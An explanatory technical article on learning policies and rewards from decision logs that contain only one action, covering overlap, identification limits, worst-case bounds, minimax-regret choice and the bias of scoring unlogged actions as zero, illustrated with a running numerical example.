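# Learning a reward from data that contains only one kind of action

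## What a log with only one action contains

Systems that make decisions usually leave a fixed record, or log, of the situations they met, the actions they took and, in many cases, how well each action turned out. Engineers, economists and medical researchers study such logs to find better ways of deciding without running a new experiment. Most of their methods compare different actions taken in similar situations. For example, if a streaming service sometimes recommended a film and sometimes a podcast to similar users, its log holds evidence about both. Learning is much harder when the log contains only one kind of action. The learner, the person or program studying the log, must then judge how good that action is, whether the alternative would have been better, and what to do in future, without any record of the alternative.

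Such logs are common. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) note in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that large industrial systems often choose deterministically, giving the same response to the same input every time, because choosing randomly among a huge number of options is inefficient and risky. Such a system may still show different items to different users, but its log holds only one action for any given user.

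Several fields have worked on this problem largely apart from one another, and their vocabularies differ. A small example fixes the terms.

### The running example

A system handles 1,000 requests and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for each. It can take action A or action B every time, but it always takes A. A earns an average of 0.8 in the 600 requests of kind 1 and 0.2 in the 400 requests of kind 2. B's true average is 0.5 for both kinds, but the learner does not know this.

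The kind of request is the context, the situation in which the system chooses an action. The reward is a number that measures how good the action was in that context. Suppose each reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then the log contains 480 successes and 120 failures for requests of kind 1, and 80 successes and 320 failures for requests of kind 2.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each context. The policy that produced the log is called the logging policy. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) lays out the standard set-up formally. Each row of the log has four entries: the context, the action, the reward, and the probability with which the logging policy picked that action. Here the last entry is 1 in every row, because the logging policy always picks A.

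The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn in use. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, define it as an expectation over the contexts that arrive, the actions the policy picks and the rewards that follow. With a finite number of contexts $x$ and actions $a$, that is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_x P(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(a,x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of requests with context $x$, $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ there, and $\mu(a,x)$ is the true average reward of that action in that context. The example allows four policies that never randomise within a kind of request.

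| Policy | Calculation | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Always B | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
| A in kind 1, B in kind 2 | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.68 |
| B in kind 1, A in kind 2 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.38 |

The learner can get the 0.56 by averaging the 1,000 recorded rewards. The other three values depend on the 0.5, which is not in the log. So although the best policy beats the current one by 0.12, the learner has no direct evidence that it does.

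A popular way to turn a log into a policy is to fit a model that predicts the reward of each action in each context, then take the action with the highest prediction. Sachdeva and colleagues call this approach direct modelling, and the resulting rule is an argmax policy. In the example, the policy needs a predicted reward for B, but the data contain no rewards for B, so the prediction has to come from the model's design, a default setting or a guess. It does not have to be accurate, since any prediction between 0.2 and 0.8 yields the best policy, worth 0.68. A prediction below 0.2, such as the common default of zero, leaves the system at "always A". A prediction above 0.8 switches it to "always B" and lowers the value to 0.50, which is worse than leaving the system unchanged.

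The example also assumes that the system's action does not affect which request arrives next. Researchers call this setting a contextual bandit. When actions do affect later situations, as when a treatment changes the condition of the patient a doctor sees tomorrow, researchers usually call the context the "state".

### What "no negative examples" can mean

The log contains 440 failures, so it is misleading to call it data without negative examples, as people often do with one-action data. That phrase can mean at least three different gaps, and a method built for one may not help with another.

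The log in the running example records every outcome, good and bad, but the action never varies. The 320 failures in kind 2 show that A does badly there on the reward scale, but not that it does worse than B. If B earned 0.1 on those requests, A would be the right choice despite its failures. Off-policy learning and offline reinforcement learning are two families of methods that deal with records like this. Off-policy learning estimates the value of new policies from a log that a different policy produced, and offline reinforcement learning does the same for sequences of actions that change later states. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two typical cases: a hospital that cannot rerun treatments on past patients and has to learn from the records on file, and a driving company that has to extract a policy from logs of human driving. The basic tools of both families rely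 on overlap, the condition that the logging policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy might take. The policy "always A" violates this condition completely because it never takes any other action.

Without the reward column, the log contains only 1,000 contexts, each with an A beside it. We can't infer anything about the reward of either action from this log without a further assumption. Economists and roboticists routinely work with such records. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) lists workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments and expert pilots flying helicopters. In each case, the analyst sees the choices and wants to infer what the chooser was trying to achieve.

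The extra assumption is that the chooser chose competently. If so, picking A is a sign that A was better. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, starts from this assumption, as do the discrete choice models of econometrics. Kang proves that the standard versions of the two are the same probabilistic model.

How far to trust the assumption depends on who made the choices. In the running example, it would give the wrong answer for kind 2, where the system kept choosing an action worth 0.2 over one worth 0.5. An analyst can also mistake a sound decision for a poor one. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a record may lack information that the decision-maker had at the time. A doctor who acted on something visible at the bedside but absent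 from the chart can look careless in the data, and the reward inferred from that decision will then be misleading.

The remaining gap is in the labels. Suppose a reviewer went through part of the log, marked 300 of the 560 successes as good, and marked nothing else. The other 700 rows contain 260 successes and 440 failures, with nothing to tell them apart. Positive-unlabelled learning covers methods for this situation. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) defines it as binary classification in which the learner receives labels for some of the positive cases and no negative ones.

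Recommender systems produce a lot of data of this kind. Xiao and Wang (2022), in *Towards Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Policies with Human Feedback*, observe that a click is a fairly clear sign of interest, while a missing click could mean either dislike or an unlabelled positive. According to *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026), language model evaluation data has a similar structure. People have compared a small share of the answer pairs, and the rest have only a judgment from another language model, which may not match what a person would have preferred.

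Even if the learner sorted the 700 unmarked rows perfectly, it would only restore the original log, which shows which uses of A succeeded but contains no rows with B.

### A lender and a language model

Lending is the textbook case, though it differs importantly from the running example. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate decisions on very small loans. Human loan officers had made the past decisions, and the company had repayment data only for the loans they approved. It could easily check the AI system's decisions where the system was stricter than the officers, by seeing whether the borrowers defaulted as predicted. It couldn't check the decisions where the system was more lenient, because those loans had never been made.

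Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists laboratory testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation among the fields besides banking where researchers have found it.

In lending, however, a bank knows what it earns by refusing an applicant. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) models rejection as having a known, constant reward, so only the reward of acceptance has to be learned. If B in the running example were a refusal with a known value of 0.5, the learner could compare it with A's 0.8 and 0.2 and arrive at the 0.68 policy with no new data. The lender doesn't know what it would have earned by granting loans to the people it turned away. The running example is harder in this respect, because B's reward is unknown everywhere.

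A lender who retrains only on approved applicants, ignoring the missing outcomes of those rejected, can end up with a badly wrong model. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Every applicant would repay, and a single feature equals −1 for nine in ten of them and +1 for the rest. The lender's model multiplies this feature by a weight between zero and some maximum, and approves anyone whose score is zero or more. With any positive weight, it approves only the +1 applicants. They all repay, so retraining on them pushes the weight up to its maximum. Training on the full population would have pushed it down to zero, where the model approves everyone. The two weights are as far apart as the model allows, and collecting more data on approved loans would not bring them closer.

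Fine-tuning a language model on approved answers differs from the previous cases because the missing data once existed. In methods such as STaR and ReST, a model writes many answers, a filter keeps the good ones, and the developers train on those. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* why people throw the bad answers away. Training on good answers alone is stable, but the simplest rule for using bad answers lowers the probability of each one with no limit on how far it can fall, which eventually breaks the model.

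Keeping only the good answers also has drawbacks. On hard problems few answers survive the filter, the computation used to generate the rest is wasted, and the training objective rewards the model for staying close to the one that wrote the answers. Le Roux and colleagues kept the bad answers and reduced their weight as the model became less likely to produce them. On two sets of mathematics problems, this beat training on good answers alone. After several rounds, with some curation of the data, a model with 8 billion parameters matched one with 70 billion. This is decent evidence that the answers a filter would discard contain useful information, at least where an automatic check can tell right answers from wrong ones.

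### Why the alternative is missing

A log may contain no instances of action B because the system chose not to take it, could not take it, or took it in rows that somebody later removed. The context, action and reward columns are identical in all three cases, but the conclusions a learner can justifiably draw from them depend on which case applies.

Sometimes B was impossible. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes exposures that cannot occur from those that could occur but happen to be rare or absent in the data. Its example of an impossible exposure is a hysterectomy for someone born without a uterus. The effect of the operation on that person is undefined, so there is no unobserved average to estimate. When B is impossible in a context, it is sensible to drop it from the list of actions for that context.

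More often, B was possible in principle but unavailable in practice. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025) discusses mobile stroke units, ambulances that can diagnose and treat a stroke on the spot. Patients who live beyond a unit's operating radius never appear in the data as having received this care. It would have had some effect on them, and a health service considering buying more units needs to know that effect. But its absence from their records doesn't mean that anyone judged it worse. The same is true of an action that a rule forbade. Its reward exists, and matters if the rule might change, but the choice of A reflects only the rule.

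This distinction matters most when the learner infers preferences from choices. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

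The researchers also simulated the error on a grid with patches of lava. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, and so demonstrated a long route that crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. It therefore inferred a badly wrong reward, and acted worse than a robot that knew which routes the person had considered. The size of the loss means little because these were toy worlds with simulated people, but the mechanism is general. A choice is evidence against another option only if the chooser could have taken that option and had considered it.

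When someone has deleted B from the record, the learner should look for the original data before trying a sophisticated estimator. Analyzing the remaining rows won't reveal the deletion, so the learner has to ask whoever kept the log.

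## Working out which rewards the log can determine

Once the learner has established that B was possible and that nobody deleted it from the record, the next step is to work out what the log determines about A and B, and how to choose among the possibilities it leaves open.

### Overlap and identification

With $\pi_0$ for the logging policy and $\pi$ for a new one, the overlap condition requires that, for every context $x$ and action $a$,

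$$\pi(a\mid x)>0\ \Rightarrow\ \pi_0(a\mid x)>0.$$

In the running example, "always A" is the only policy that satisfies this condition. Even a policy that takes B once in a thousand requests violates it. Violations are common in practice. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) gives the examples of clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for some patients and advertising systems that never show certain ads outside set criteria.

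Overlap matters for identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes identification problems from statistical imprecision, following the economist Koopmans, who formalised the difference in 1949. More rows reduce imprecision, but only a different kind of data or a further assumption can reduce an identification problem.

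The running example has both problems. The estimate of A's success rate in kind 1 uses 600 rows, so its standard error is about 0.016, and four times as many rows would halve that. B's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, whether the log has 1,000 rows or a billion.

### Two worlds that produce the same log

The proof takes only a few lines. Imagine two worlds with the same mix of requests, the same logging policy and the same rewards for A. In the first world B always fails, and in the second it always succeeds. Let row $i$ of a log record the context $x_i$, the action $a_i$ and the reward $r_i$. Each row contributes three factors to the log's probability: how likely the context is, how likely the logging policy is to pick the recorded action there, and how likely that action is to earn the recorded reward. Multiplying these factors over all the rows gives the probability of the whole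 log.

Every $a_i$ is A, so the product contains reward probabilities only for A. It therefore has the same value in both worlds for every possible log. Any method of analysis turns a log into an answer, possibly using randomness. Since the two worlds produce the same logs with the same probabilities, the method gives the same answers with the same probabilities in both. But "always B" is worth 0 in the first world and 1 in the second, so any estimate of its value is off by at least 0.5 in at least one of them.

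Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, use this argument to prove a general lower bound. If mean rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the worst-case expected squared error of any estimator is at least

$$\tfrac14\,R_{\max}^2\,\pi(B)^2\,p_n,$$

where $\pi(B)$ is the probability that the new policy takes B and $p_n$ is the probability that B appears nowhere in a log of $n$ rows. If the logging policy had picked B at random one time in a hundred, $p_n$ would be about 0.00004 for 1,000 rows and this obstacle would all but vanish. If it never picks B, $p_n$ is 1 for every $n$. For "always B" the bound is then 0.25, which a learner can match by ignoring the log and answering 0.5.

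The less often a policy departs from the log, the less uncertain its value is. In their lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, Agarwal and Kakade (2019) give the rule of thumb that if two policies systematically disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of contexts, an error of order $\varepsilon$ is unavoidable in general. Switching to B only in kind 2 changes 40% of requests, so the policy's value differs by 0.4 between the two worlds, and any estimate is off by at least 0.2 in one of them.

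A log like this may not even help a learner that can later run its own experiments. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) constructs a case with three actions where the log contains only the third, which was best when the log was made. The learner then acts in a changed environment where the first action is best. The learner's total loss over $K$ rounds still grows like $\sqrt{K}$, however long the log is.

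*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* expresses the same limit through a coefficient that measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. When that coefficient is infinite, as it is here, no method can guarantee improvement without further assumptions. A guess about B can still lead to the best policy, but nothing in the log can justify that guess.

### What the log does determine

The log determines the mean and variance of A's reward in each context, and the value of always taking A. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.2 in the two kinds of context, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both.

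These estimates avoid a common problem with observational records. When doctors give A to some patients and B to others, the patients who get A may be healthier in ways that the record omits, which would make A look better than it is. A system that always takes A doesn't choose which of the requests it handles get A, so it cannot have reserved A for the favourable ones. The estimates can still go out of date, because they predict the future only if the distribution of contexts and rewards stays the same, as Agarwal and Kakade point out.

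If no reward can exceed 1, the log also shows that B can beat A by at most 0.2 in kind 1 and 0.8 in kind 2.

### When B also changes what happens next

In the running example, the learner lacks one number about B in each context. When actions affect later states, it lacks two things: the reward that B earns immediately and the state that B leads to. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, write the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

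$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\bigl[V^*(s')\bigr].$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the probability distribution over the next state $s'$, and $V^*(s')$ is the highest expected return from $s'$ under any policy. For an action that never appears in the log, both terms on the right are unknown.

We can sometimes reasonably assume that reward depends only on the state reached. Suppose a hospital scores 1 for each patient who is stable the next morning and 0 otherwise, whatever the treatment. Records of treatment A then show the reward for each outcome, but not how often treatment B would stabilize an unstable patient by morning. That probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so B's expected score is as uncertain as before.

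The assumption makes the missing evidence easier to find. Records of which states B leads to would be enough, even without rewards, and so would a reliable simulator. Neither would be enough if B can lead to states that A never reached, such as a side effect that none of A's patients had, because the log contains no rewards for those states.

Even accurate values may not be enough to choose a policy. Liu and colleagues construct a problem where the first choice leads, through one of many intermediate states, to one of two final states. Both final states are worth 1 to someone who knows the right action there. The log contains the right action for one final state, but for the other, the right action is one of two that the logging policy never took. The learner should head for the state whose right action is in the log, but it cannot tell from the values which first choice leads there, because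 both states have the same value.

The log covers the best policy well, and the learner is given only four candidate value functions, including the true one. Even so, the number of samples the learner needs grows with the smaller of the square root of the number of states and $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in immediate reward between the two opening choices. With many states and a tiny $\Delta$, no practical log would be long enough.

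### Worst-case bounds

Although the log can't fix B's reward, the reward scale limits it. Manski derived the standard bounds in 1990 by splitting an action's mean reward into an observed and an unobserved part. Suppose the log shows action $a$ in a share $p_a$ of requests, with observed mean $m_a$, and rewards must lie between 0 and 1. In the remaining requests, $a$ would have earned somewhere between 0 and 1 on average, so its overall mean $\mu_a$ satisfies

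$$p_a m_a\ \le\ \mu_a\ \le\ p_a m_a+(1-p_a).$$

The width of this interval is $1-p_a$, the share of requests for which the action is not logged. If the log contains only action A, the interval for A has zero width and the interval for B is the whole scale. The bounds are sharp, meaning every value between them is compatible with the data.

The same calculation bounds each policy's value. Requests that get A contribute a known amount, and requests that get B contribute between zero and their full share.

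| Policy | Lowest value | Highest value | Change from "always A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | −0.56 to +0.44 |
| A in kind 1, B in kind 2 | 0.48 | 0.88 | −0.08 to +0.32 |
| B in kind 1, A in kind 2 | 0.08 | 0.68 | −0.48 to +0.12 |

For the switch in kind 2, the range runs from 0.4 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.08 to 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.32. So the log is useful for judging this switch, because it shows that switching could lose only a little and might gain a lot. In kind 1, switching could lose a lot and gain only a little.

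Two common ways of narrowing such bounds fail here. The first assumes that missing rewards have the same average as observed ones, but the log contains no observed rewards for B. The second combines bounds from groups that used an action to different extents. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records bound a treatment's survival rate at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the true rate is the same for all their patients, it must lie in all three intervals, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. A clinician who never used the treatment contributes the interval from 0 to 1, so if no clinician used it, the combined interval is also 0 to 1.

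The bounds also depend on the assumed limits of the reward scale. If rewards have no upper or lower limit, the log gives no bound on B. Limits taken from the rewards observed for A may not apply to B.

### Choosing when either action could be better

The cautious rule, called maximin in decision theory, picks the policy with the best worst case. It scores B at 0 and so keeps "always A", which guarantees 0.56. Higbee (2022), in *Policy Learning with New Treatments*, points out that maximin never adopts an untried treatment unless that treatment is certain to beat the existing ones. With only one action in the log, the system therefore keeps A, however poor it is, as long as B could be worse. The opposite rule scores B at 1 and switches every request to B, which guarantees only 0.

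A third rule, minimax regret, looks at how much the learner could lose through a wrong choice. Regret is the difference between the reward of the best action and the reward the policy actually earns. Take a context where A's mean is $m$, and let the policy choose B with probability $q$. If B's mean $b$ is above $m$, the regret is $(1-q)(b-m)$, which is largest when $b=1$. If $b$ is below $m$, the regret is $q(m-b)$, which is largest when $b=0$. The worst case is therefore

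$$\max\bigl\{(1-q)(1-m),\ qm\bigr\}.$$

Raising $q$ makes the first term smaller and the second larger, so the maximum is smallest where they are equal. Setting $(1-q)(1-m)=qm$ gives $q=1-m$, with a worst regret of $m(1-m)$. The policy therefore takes B with probability 0.2 in kind 1, where $m$ is 0.8, and with probability 0.8 in kind 2, where $m$ is 0.2. The worst regret is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives the general formula, which also covers logs that contain some of each action.

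Mixing the two actions hedges against both possible mistakes. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) explains that, under minimax regret, everyone gets the same action only when that action is at least as good in every possible case. The mixture also produces some records of B, which a later trial could use.

If the system must pick one action for each kind of request, the worst regret is $1-m$ for A and $m$ for B, so the rule picks B wherever $m$ is below 0.5. This is equivalent to scoring B at the midpoint of its bounds. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) finds the same dependence on the midpoint in a more general setting.

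| Rule | Probability of B in kind 1 | Probability of B in kind 2 | Worst regret overall | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Assume the best | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Minimax regret, one action per kind | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Minimax regret, mixing allowed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.62 |

The 0.68 in the third row is partly luck, because B's true mean equals the midpoint. If B's true mean had been 0.1, the switch in kind 2 would have lowered the value to 0.52.

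Minimax regret also depends on the assumed scale. If B might earn as much as 2, the rule raises B's share in kind 1 from 0.2 to 0.6 without any new evidence. More generally, the rule can favour an action because little is known about it. *Econometrics For Decision Making* illustrates this with male juvenile offenders in Utah. Judges confined 11% of them, and 23% of that group committed no new offence within two years. Among the 89% who were not confined, 41% committed no new offence in that time.

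With no assumptions about how the judges chose, the success rate would be between 0.03 and 0.92 if they confined everyone and between 0.36 and 0.47 if they confined nobody. The largest possible regret is 0.45 for confining everyone and 0.55 for confining nobody. Confining everyone is therefore the minimax-regret choice, despite confinement's poorer record, because its upper bound is so high. The maximin choice would be to confine nobody, because that option has the higher lower bound.

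A learner willing to put probabilities on B's reward can maximise the expected value. But Higbee warns that, for an untried treatment, those initial beliefs still have a substantial influence even in large samples. If B never appears in the log and no link to A is assumed, the log doesn't change those beliefs at all. Choosing between these rules means choosing how much risk to accept. Keeping A is sensible where a failure of B could be catastrophic. If the reward scale captures all the harm B could do, the bounds support trying B much more strongly in kind 2 than in kind 1.

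### Narrowing the bounds with smoothness

When B appears in some contexts and not in others, the learner can often assume that similar contexts give similar rewards. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, make this precise with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast B's mean reward can change: between two contexts at distance $d$, it can differ by at most $L\times d$. Each context $x'$ where the log contains B then restricts B's reward in a context $x$ where it does not:

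$$\mu(B,x')-L\,d(x,x')\ \le\ \mu(B,x)\ \le\ \mu(B,x')+L\,d(x,x').$$

The learner uses the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, counting the ends of the reward scale as limits too. Suppose the system in the running example had sometimes taken B in kind 1, and B's reward there averaged 0.5. If the two kinds are 0.3 apart and $L$ is 1, B's mean in kind 2 must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Switching kind 2 to B then changes the total by between 0 and +0.24, so the switch can no longer lower the total.

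Khan and colleagues tested the method on a data set about yeast proteins, which they turned into a decision problem with four actions. Their logging policy never took an action whose probability under a fitted model was below 0.05. With 10,000 rows, the intervals contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 97% of runs for $L=3$ and 98% for $L=5$, compared with 99% for the plain worst-case bounds. With $L=1$, the intervals failed every time because the fitted rewards varied faster than the assumption allowed.

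They also used an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page from 2009, when the site chose its featured articles at random. They discarded some visits to simulate a more selective log, then estimated click rates for policies that showed articles to users who never saw them in that log. Between 4% and 17% of visits lacked overlap, depending on the policy. With $L=1$, the intervals were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case bounds. Simple extrapolation from a model overestimated the click rates.

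$L$ is hard to choose. The data can show that a value is too small but not that it is large enough, because rewards may change faster where the action is missing. Khan and colleagues suggest deciding what a policy must achieve to be deployed, finding the largest $L$ at which the bounds still guarantee that, and judging whether that $L$ is plausible.

None of this helps when B is absent from every context. There is then no $x'$ to start from, so the only bounds on B's mean are the ends of the reward scale. Even the strongest version, $L=0$, which makes B's mean the same in all contexts, allows that mean to be any value from 0 to 1.

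Such an assumption can still affect the decision by linking the contexts. The minimax calculation above allowed B to be excellent in one kind and useless in the other. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) notes that solving each context separately can be optimal if no restriction links them. If B's mean must be the same in both kinds, the range for B's reward is still 0 to 1, but the best mixture takes B about 7% of the time in kind 1 and always in kind 2, and the worst regret falls from 0.16 to about 0.11.

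More recent work relaxes the overlap requirement. Tamano uses each user's earlier contexts, so an action missing for users in one current situation can be evaluated from users with a similar history. The log must still contain the action for some of those users.

### What similarity between actions would have to supply

The log never contains B, so the learner can extrapolate only from A's rewards and needs an assumption that connects the two actions. Suppose an expert is confident that B's mean reward differs from A's by at most 0.1 in any context. In kind 2, B's mean then lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and switching changes the total by between −0.04 and +0.04. This assumption limits the possible loss from switching, but it can't show that B is better, because an interval centred on A's mean reward always includes lower values.

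An assumption can favour B only if it limits which way B's reward can differ from A's. If the expert knows that B never does worse than A in kind 2, B's mean reward there is at least 0.2, so switching to B cannot lower the mean reward. Higbee applied this kind of reasoning to an experiment in rural Kenya that offered households a connection to the electrical grid at one of four prices. He considered fifteen possible prices and assumed that demand falls as the price rises, and falls more slowly at higher prices. The policy that minimised the largest possible regret under these assumptions assigned more than 97% of the population a price that the experiment had not tested.

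This approach suits prices because they lie on a scale and the experiment had tested four of them. If it had tested only one, the assumption that demand falls with price would still imply that a discount could not reduce the number of households that connect, but the data would not show whether the extra connections justified the cost.

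## Scoring the missing action as zero and taking the highest-scoring action

The log doesn't determine B's reward, which could be anywhere on the reward scale, but a program that has to pick an action for every request needs a single score for B. Often that score is zero only because of how the program stores or weights its data. The program then takes the highest-scoring action, so its policy depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, and that is usually an accident of how the rewards were recorded.

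### How B gets a score of zero

The simplest case is a table of estimated rewards with a cell for each action in each context. The programmer sets every cell to zero, and the program updates a cell whenever that action appears in the log for that context. In the running example, A's cells move to 0.8 and 0.2, and B's cells stay at zero.

An analyst can also enter the zeros by hand. In a spreadsheet with one reward column per action, every row has a number under A and a blank under B. Many programs don't accept blanks, so the analyst fills them with zeros.

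A less visible source of zeros is inverse propensity scoring (IPS), a standard way to estimate a new policy's value from a log. A propensity is the probability with which the logging policy took the recorded action. Sachdeva and colleagues write the estimate as

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

If the logging policy took B on one request in a hundred, the estimate of the value of "always B" would multiply each of B's rewards by 100, to make up for the 99 requests where B's reward wasn't observed. The estimate is right on average as long as overlap holds.

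Chen, Gummadi and colleagues point out in *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making* that IPS is equivalent to filling in zero for every unobserved reward and dividing every observed reward by its propensity. They call this "a pretty lame inference principle", though an unbiased one. Dividing by the propensity inflates the observed rewards enough to offset the zeros on average. A log without B has no observed rewards to offset B's zeros, so IPS scores B as zero.

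Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the resulting bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}(\pi)\bigr]-V(\pi)=-\sum_x P(x)\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(a,x).$$

The IPS estimate leaves out all the reward the policy would get from actions that the logging policy never takes. In the running example, the estimate is 0.48 instead of 0.68 for "A in kind 1, B in kind 2", and 0 instead of 0.50 for "always B".

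More data would not reveal the problem. Douglas and colleagues note that the IPS estimate for a policy that takes only unlogged actions is exactly zero in every sample, so it has no variance. Judging estimates by their error bars would therefore make this one look the most reliable.

### The policy that results

With B scored at zero, the estimated value of a policy is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\sum_x P(x)\,\pi(A\mid x)\,\hat\mu(A,x),$$

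where $\hat\mu(A,x)$ is A's estimated reward in context $x$. Each context adds an amount proportional to the probability of taking A there. If A's estimated reward is positive, the sum is largest when that probability is 1. If it is negative, the sum is largest when the probability is 0. The argmax policy therefore takes A wherever its estimated reward is above zero and B wherever it is below. When the estimate is exactly zero, the choice depends on how the program breaks ties.

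The policy therefore uses only the sign of A's reward in each context. In the running example, both averages are positive, so the policy is "always A".

### Moving the zero point

Suppose an engineer subtracts a constant from every reward before the analysis. Subtracting 0.5 would centre the scale on zero, and subtracting 1 would make each success 0 and each failure −1.

| Subtracted from every reward | A's average in kind 1 | A's average in kind 2 | Argmax policy | True value on the original scale |
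|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Always A | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | A in kind 1, B in kind 2 | 0.68 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.8 | Always B | 0.50 |

Subtracting a constant $c$ from every reward lowers the true value of every policy by $c$, so the best policy remains the best. But a policy's estimated value falls by only $c$ times the share of requests to which it assigns A, because B's score stays at zero. Subtracting $c$ therefore has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and scoring B at $c$. The table shows what happens when the learner guesses that B earns 0, 0.5 or 1. The guess of 0.5 works because it is B's true average.

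Scoring B as zero is a cautious assumption when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because zero is the worst B could do, but it assumes the best about B when rewards lie between −1 and 0. An engineer who records −1 for each complaint and 0 otherwise makes this second assumption without having decided anything about B. The argmax policy will then abandon any action that has ever drawn a complaint in favour of one that nobody has tried.

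Sachdeva and colleagues saw the effect in an experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten categories. They treated the ten labels as actions, gave a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one, and set the logging policy's small probabilities to zero so that some labels never appeared for some images. Shifting the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0 made IPS learn much worse policies.

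The zero point matters even when the log contains every action, if the model is flexible enough to fit each row separately. In *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) trained large neural networks on CIFAR-10 with labels that the logging policy chose at random. In one version they added 0.1 to every reward, so even wrong labels had a positive reward and training encouraged the policy to copy whatever label was in the log. In another they subtracted 0.1, making the reward for wrong labels negative. The first version did much worse.

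That repair relies on a right label always earning 1 and a wrong one always earning 0, but in the running example the outcomes are partly luck. If we subtract 0.5 and the model can tell every request apart, it will learn to take A in the 560 requests where A succeeded and B in the 440 where A failed, including 120 requests of kind 1, where A succeeds 80% of the time.

Commercial translation systems produce logs much like the one in the running example. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018) describes these systems as logging without exploration, and cites earlier work showing that estimators can degenerate on such data. On eBay, users could rate translated product titles from one to five stars. With star counts as rewards, even a one-star translation would have a positive reward, so IPS would favour a policy that repeated it.

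### How much the zero default can cost

Sachdeva and colleagues also derive how bad the learned policy can be with unlimited data. They define a policy's support divergence as the average probability that it takes an action the logging policy never takes. In the running example, this is the share of requests that get B. Let $D$ be the largest support divergence among the candidate policies. Their theorem states that, for some rewards between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the learner can end up with a policy that falls short of the best one by at least

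$$(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,D.$$

The proof assigns the lowest possible reward to every logged action and the highest to every unlogged action. On a scale from 0 to 1, the logged action A always has reward 0 and the unlogged action B always has reward 1. Because the learner scores B as zero too, every policy has an estimated value of zero. The learner may therefore choose "always A", whose true value is 0, even though the true value of "always B" is 1.

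Their numerical illustration uses rewards between −1 and 0. A good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes unlogged actions 60% of the time, and each of those earns −1, scoring them as zero leaves out a loss of 0.6. The bad policy then appears to be worth −0.1, the same as the good one, so the learner may choose it no matter how much data there is.

The published proof works only when rewards cannot be negative. On a scale from −1 to 0, the construction must be reversed so that A always earns 0 and B always earns −1. The learner may then choose B for every request and lose 1 each time.

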